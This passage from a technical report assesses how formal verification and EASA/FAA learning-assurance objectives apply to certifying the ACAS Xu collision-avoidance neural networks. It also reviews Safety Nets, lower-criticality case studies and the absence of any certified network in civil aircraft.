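The FAA has taken a different route, with a 2024 roadmap that contains principles rather than detailed rules. The agency favours starting with simple, low-criticality uses within the existing certification system. It will consider "learned" systems, whose weights no longer change, before "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. For a new technique, the FAA and the applicant agree on suitable evidence in a document called an issue paper.

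Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the joint standard places too much weight on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA has proposed that applicants define requirements for six characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for an ACAS Xu network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output | Agreement with the table |
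| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its specified conditions | Proofs over ranges of input, plus tests outside them |
| Expected error | How large the errors will be in use | Simulation with realistic encounters |
| Confidence | How strong the statistical evidence is | A confidence interval for the error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Proofs that an advisory stays the same over a range |
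| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | An analysis of the table's grid |

Formal proofs fit this approach fairly well because they concern the finished network. They provide direct evidence about its behaviour and sensitivity but do not measure its expected error.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) identifies collision avoidance as a promising application but finds uncertainty about how to certify it. The report evaluates existing verification methods, run-time assurance, and plans for handling failures, and recommends new standards specific to AI. The research ended in September 2024, so the findings are older than the publication date suggests.

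### The W-shaped process

EASA uses the term learning assurance for the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs as required. Learning assurance extends the V-shaped process used for other aircraft systems, in which engineers work down from system requirements to a detailed design, then back up through tests of increasingly large parts. The extended process is W-shaped because it adds a second V for learning.

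EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the stages. Daedalean is a Swiss company that develops machine learning for aircraft. For ACAS Xu, the work could proceed as follows:

1. Derive the network's requirements from those of the system, for example that it must issue the table's advisory in every situation.
2. Manage the data, by showing that the table is correct and covers the specified conditions.
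3. Plan the learning process, including the size of the network, the penalty for errors and the standard it must reach.
4. Train the network.
5. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
6. Convert it into a program for the avionics.
7. Verify that program and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. Verify the data and the learning process independently, and confirm that the system meets its original requirements.

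Most proofs about ACAS Xu belong to stage 5. The system-level requirements determine whether the properties are worth proving, and stage 7 determines whether the proofs hold on the aircraft.

#### LM-04: a limit on the generalisation gap

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Generalisation is a network's ability to perform well on inputs outside its training data. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the error in development, E_in, and the error in operation, E_out:

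G = |E_out − E_in|

A bound usually takes the form of a statement that G is smaller than some tolerance ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. One classical bound that EASA gives is

G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns networks of a given design can fit.

This bound is nearly useless for a large network. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks learned from about 2.7 million points of the table. A deep network's VC dimension, d, is usually larger than its number of weights, which is about 13,000 here, but even with d = 13,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.17. A network that disagreed with the table at 2% of the training points could therefore disagree at up to 19% of other inputs. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would take about 230 billion examples per network. The formula also assumes that the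 examples are a random sample, but the table is a regular grid.

Another option EASA mentions is a bound that is calculated from separate test data and does not depend on the size of the network. By a standard inequality, about 1.5 million independent test cases would limit the difference between the test error and the true error to 0.001 with 95% confidence. The cases would have to come from the same mix of encounters that the aircraft will meet.

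Both bounds limit an average, so a network could satisfy either and still give the wrong advisory every time a rare, dangerous geometry occurred. A formal proof can rule out wrong advisories in such a geometry, but it does not provide the average.

#### LM-10 and IMP-11: verification against requirements

LM-10 requires engineers to verify the trained network against its requirements. EASA recommends testing the network and using analysis to confirm that the tests cover every requirement. IMP-11 requires the same kind of verification for the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, once engineers have integrated it with its data processing.

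The repaired toy network shows why both LM-10 and IMP-11 are necessary. It satisfies its requirement in exact arithmetic, so a proof could support LM-10. But if a programmer stored the constant 0.31 to one decimal place, as 0.3, both advisories would score 0.5 at x = 0.6, and a program that resolved ties in favour of "clear" would break the requirement. The original proof would still be correct, but the implementation would not satisfy IMP-11.

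### A verified decision set against the objectives

The table below assesses a verified decision set obtained by using a sound tool to prove a stated property of the network. The wording of the objectives is simplified.

| Objective | What engineers have to do | What the verified set contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Bound the generalisation gap | An exact result for one property over the checked range | Partly met |
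| LM-09 | Measure performance on test data | Nothing | Untouched |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained network against its requirements | Complete verification of one requirement | Partly met |
| LM-11 | Analyse how changes in the training data or starting weights affect learning | Nothing | Untouched |
| LM-12 | Show that input disturbances do not upset the output in any specified condition | A result wherever the property fixes one advisory | Partly met |
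| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including unfamiliar inputs | Coverage of extreme cases within the checked range | Partly met |
| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bound on test data | Nothing | Untouched |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification of the trained network is complete | Nothing | Untouched |
| IMP-11 | Verify the version on the aircraft against its requirements | Nothing, unless the proof covers that version | Untouched |

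The verified set meets none of these objectives in full. The published Illinois case study would receive less credit than the table indicates, because Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not name the property they checked.

Engineers could complete LM-10 by stating every requirement on the network and verifying each one. They could address IMP-11 by analysing the compiled program and accounting for rounding. LM-11 is harder to satisfy because it concerns what would happen if engineers trained the network again, which no proof about the finished network can establish.

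EASA calls formal methods a promising way to meet LM-13, but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, meaning checks near particular inputs. That limit is less strict for networks as small as ACAS Xu's. Current tools can prove or disprove even property 7, which covers every input its network accepts.

The table does not cover all of EASA's objectives. EASA also expects applicants to assess safety at system level, manage data, explain outputs to users, consider human factors and record data in service. A verified decision set might support the safety assessment, but it cannot show that a remote pilot will understand a sudden reversal or that the sensors will detect an intruder.

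### Testing the claim about Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues claim that a Safety Net satisfies LM-04 by construction. The stored corrections reduce the error in development to zero. The system rounds every state to a grid point before choosing an advisory, so they conclude that the generalisation gap is also exactly zero.

This argument has an advantage over a statistical bound because it does not depend on the mix of traffic. If the error is zero at every grid point, it remains zero even when traffic includes more difficult encounters than the test data did, whereas an average error can increase.

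But whether the gap is zero depends on what counts as an error. Suppose the toy system should turn exactly when x is at least 0.6, and a Safety Net has corrected it at x = 0, 0.1, ..., 1. Its error at those points is zero. In flight, it rounds any value from 0.55 to 0.6 up to 0.6 and turns unnecessarily. If encounters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens in 5% of them:

E_in = 0, E_out = 0.05, G = 0.05

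The gap is zero only if "correct" means matching the table's advisory for the nearest grid point, as it does in Christensen and colleagues' guarantee. But LM-04 concerns the difference between development and operation, and an aircraft operates between grid points. To close this gap, engineers would need to bound the effect of rounding, which the box check that Damour and colleagues used partly does.

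Under EASA's guidance, test data for safety-related applications should also share no points with the training data, but Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for training, validation and testing. That makes sense for a network meant to memorise a finite table, and checking every entry leaves none unseen. EASA's exception for networks that imitate a more complex model allows test data generated by that model instead of real data. It does not clearly permit testing on the training points, so an applicant would need to agree the approach with EASA.

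Proposed Issue 03 also narrows the claim. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, which covers a bound stated in advance, and SU-LM-14, which covers a bound confirmed afterwards. They claim only that the exhaustive check satisfies SU-LM-14, and say that statistical bounds remain too loose to satisfy S-LM-06 for large networks. They still regard the split as favourable to Safety Nets. It does make the claim about SU-LM-14 clearer, but on their own reading a Safety Net no longer satisfies all of the old objective.

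The case for LM-10 is stronger. If the requirement is agreement with the table at every grid point, checking every point verifies it completely. The same check supports IMP-11 if engineers also run it on the avionics version. They must test the network together with the check module, the rounding and the store, because the network alone does not meet the requirement.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that even the poorest network can still be certified, because the store corrects its errors. Their argument holds for the objective of agreement at grid points, if the store fits in memory. It does not show that the network can be certified, because certification also depends on the assurance level, the table and the rest of the aircraft.

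#### The argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues had already worked out a certification argument for the earlier Safety Net, a hybrid of neural network and lookup table for ACAS Xu. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the argument is a diagram of claims and evidence in a standard notation. It links performance measurements and formal verification of generalisation to the learning-assurance objectives of the joint standard, then numbered AS6983.

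The main step is to treat the lookup table as the formal specification. If engineers show that the hybrid controller agrees with the table everywhere in the specified domain, they have exhaustively verified the controller's requirements.

This is a reasonable way to meet LM-10, but it inherits any errors in the table and the leniency of the box condition. Gabreau and colleagues did not release software that others could use to reproduce the controller, and publishing an argument does not mean a regulator has approved it.

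### Case studies at lower criticality

Formal methods have gone further in applications where mistakes are less dangerous. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 report on a collaboration between EASA and Collins Aerospace, examines a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Engineers on the ground use the estimate to plan maintenance.

The project used formal and statistical methods to check data quality, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. A typical requirement for such an estimator might be that the life it predicts should not rise when signs of wear increase and all else stays the same. A solver could search for two inputs that break this rule, much as nnenum searches for a forbidden advisory.

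EASA reports that formal methods can support several of its key certification objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The bearing study shows that engineers can apply the methods to an industrial problem. It is weaker evidence that they would work for collision avoidance, where people have only seconds to notice a mistake and each decision changes the next input.

The ADIMA study tested the certification process more broadly. Luettig and colleagues met several key EASA objectives, but found that many of the others did not apply because EASA designed its framework around human users. They also tried the Overarching Properties, an approach that the FAA supports. It asks applicants to justify three claims:

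- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: the system does what the specification requires in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything the system does beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect.

For ACAS Xu, the network's agreement with the table would support correctness. Intent requires evidence that the table keeps aircraft apart. Innocuity is harder to establish because the network produces an advisory for every input, including inputs the specification doesn't cover. Luettig and colleagues found that the properties helped them identify several doubts about ADIMA's learned components.

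Christensen and colleagues note that other researchers have shown networks to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for a few applications, including runway sign recognition. Compatibility with an assurance process does not mean that those systems are in service, and collision avoidance requires assurance at least one level higher.

### Whether any neural network has been certified

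The clearest regulatory precedent is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to a pilot. It uses a compact network in place of a slower calculation, much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table. Collins chose a Level D function because a poor suggestion wastes fuel without compromising safety, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which set minimum standards for types of equipment.

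Agreeing on the evidence is an important step, but the finished equipment must still be approved, and installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the project as showing that learned algorithms "can be certified under existing processes", but they do not report an approved installation.

Another candidate was PilotEye, a system from Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne that uses a network to detect other aircraft in camera images. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early in 2025, but this forecast does not establish that certification followed. PilotEye has a narrower function than ACAS Xu because it helps a single pilot see traffic and does not choose a manoeuvre.

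Luettig and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in entertainment systems. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference describes guidance, proposed rules and research, but no certified neural network. This omission is only weak evidence that none exists, because the paper was not a register of approvals.

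Published sources therefore show an agreed method for certifying a low-criticality network, but they do not show that any neural network has been certified for use in a civil aircraft. They also show no agreed method for collision avoidance. An applicant would have to negotiate one with a regulator, because the system would be at Level B or above, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft joint standard currently accepts learned components at those levels.
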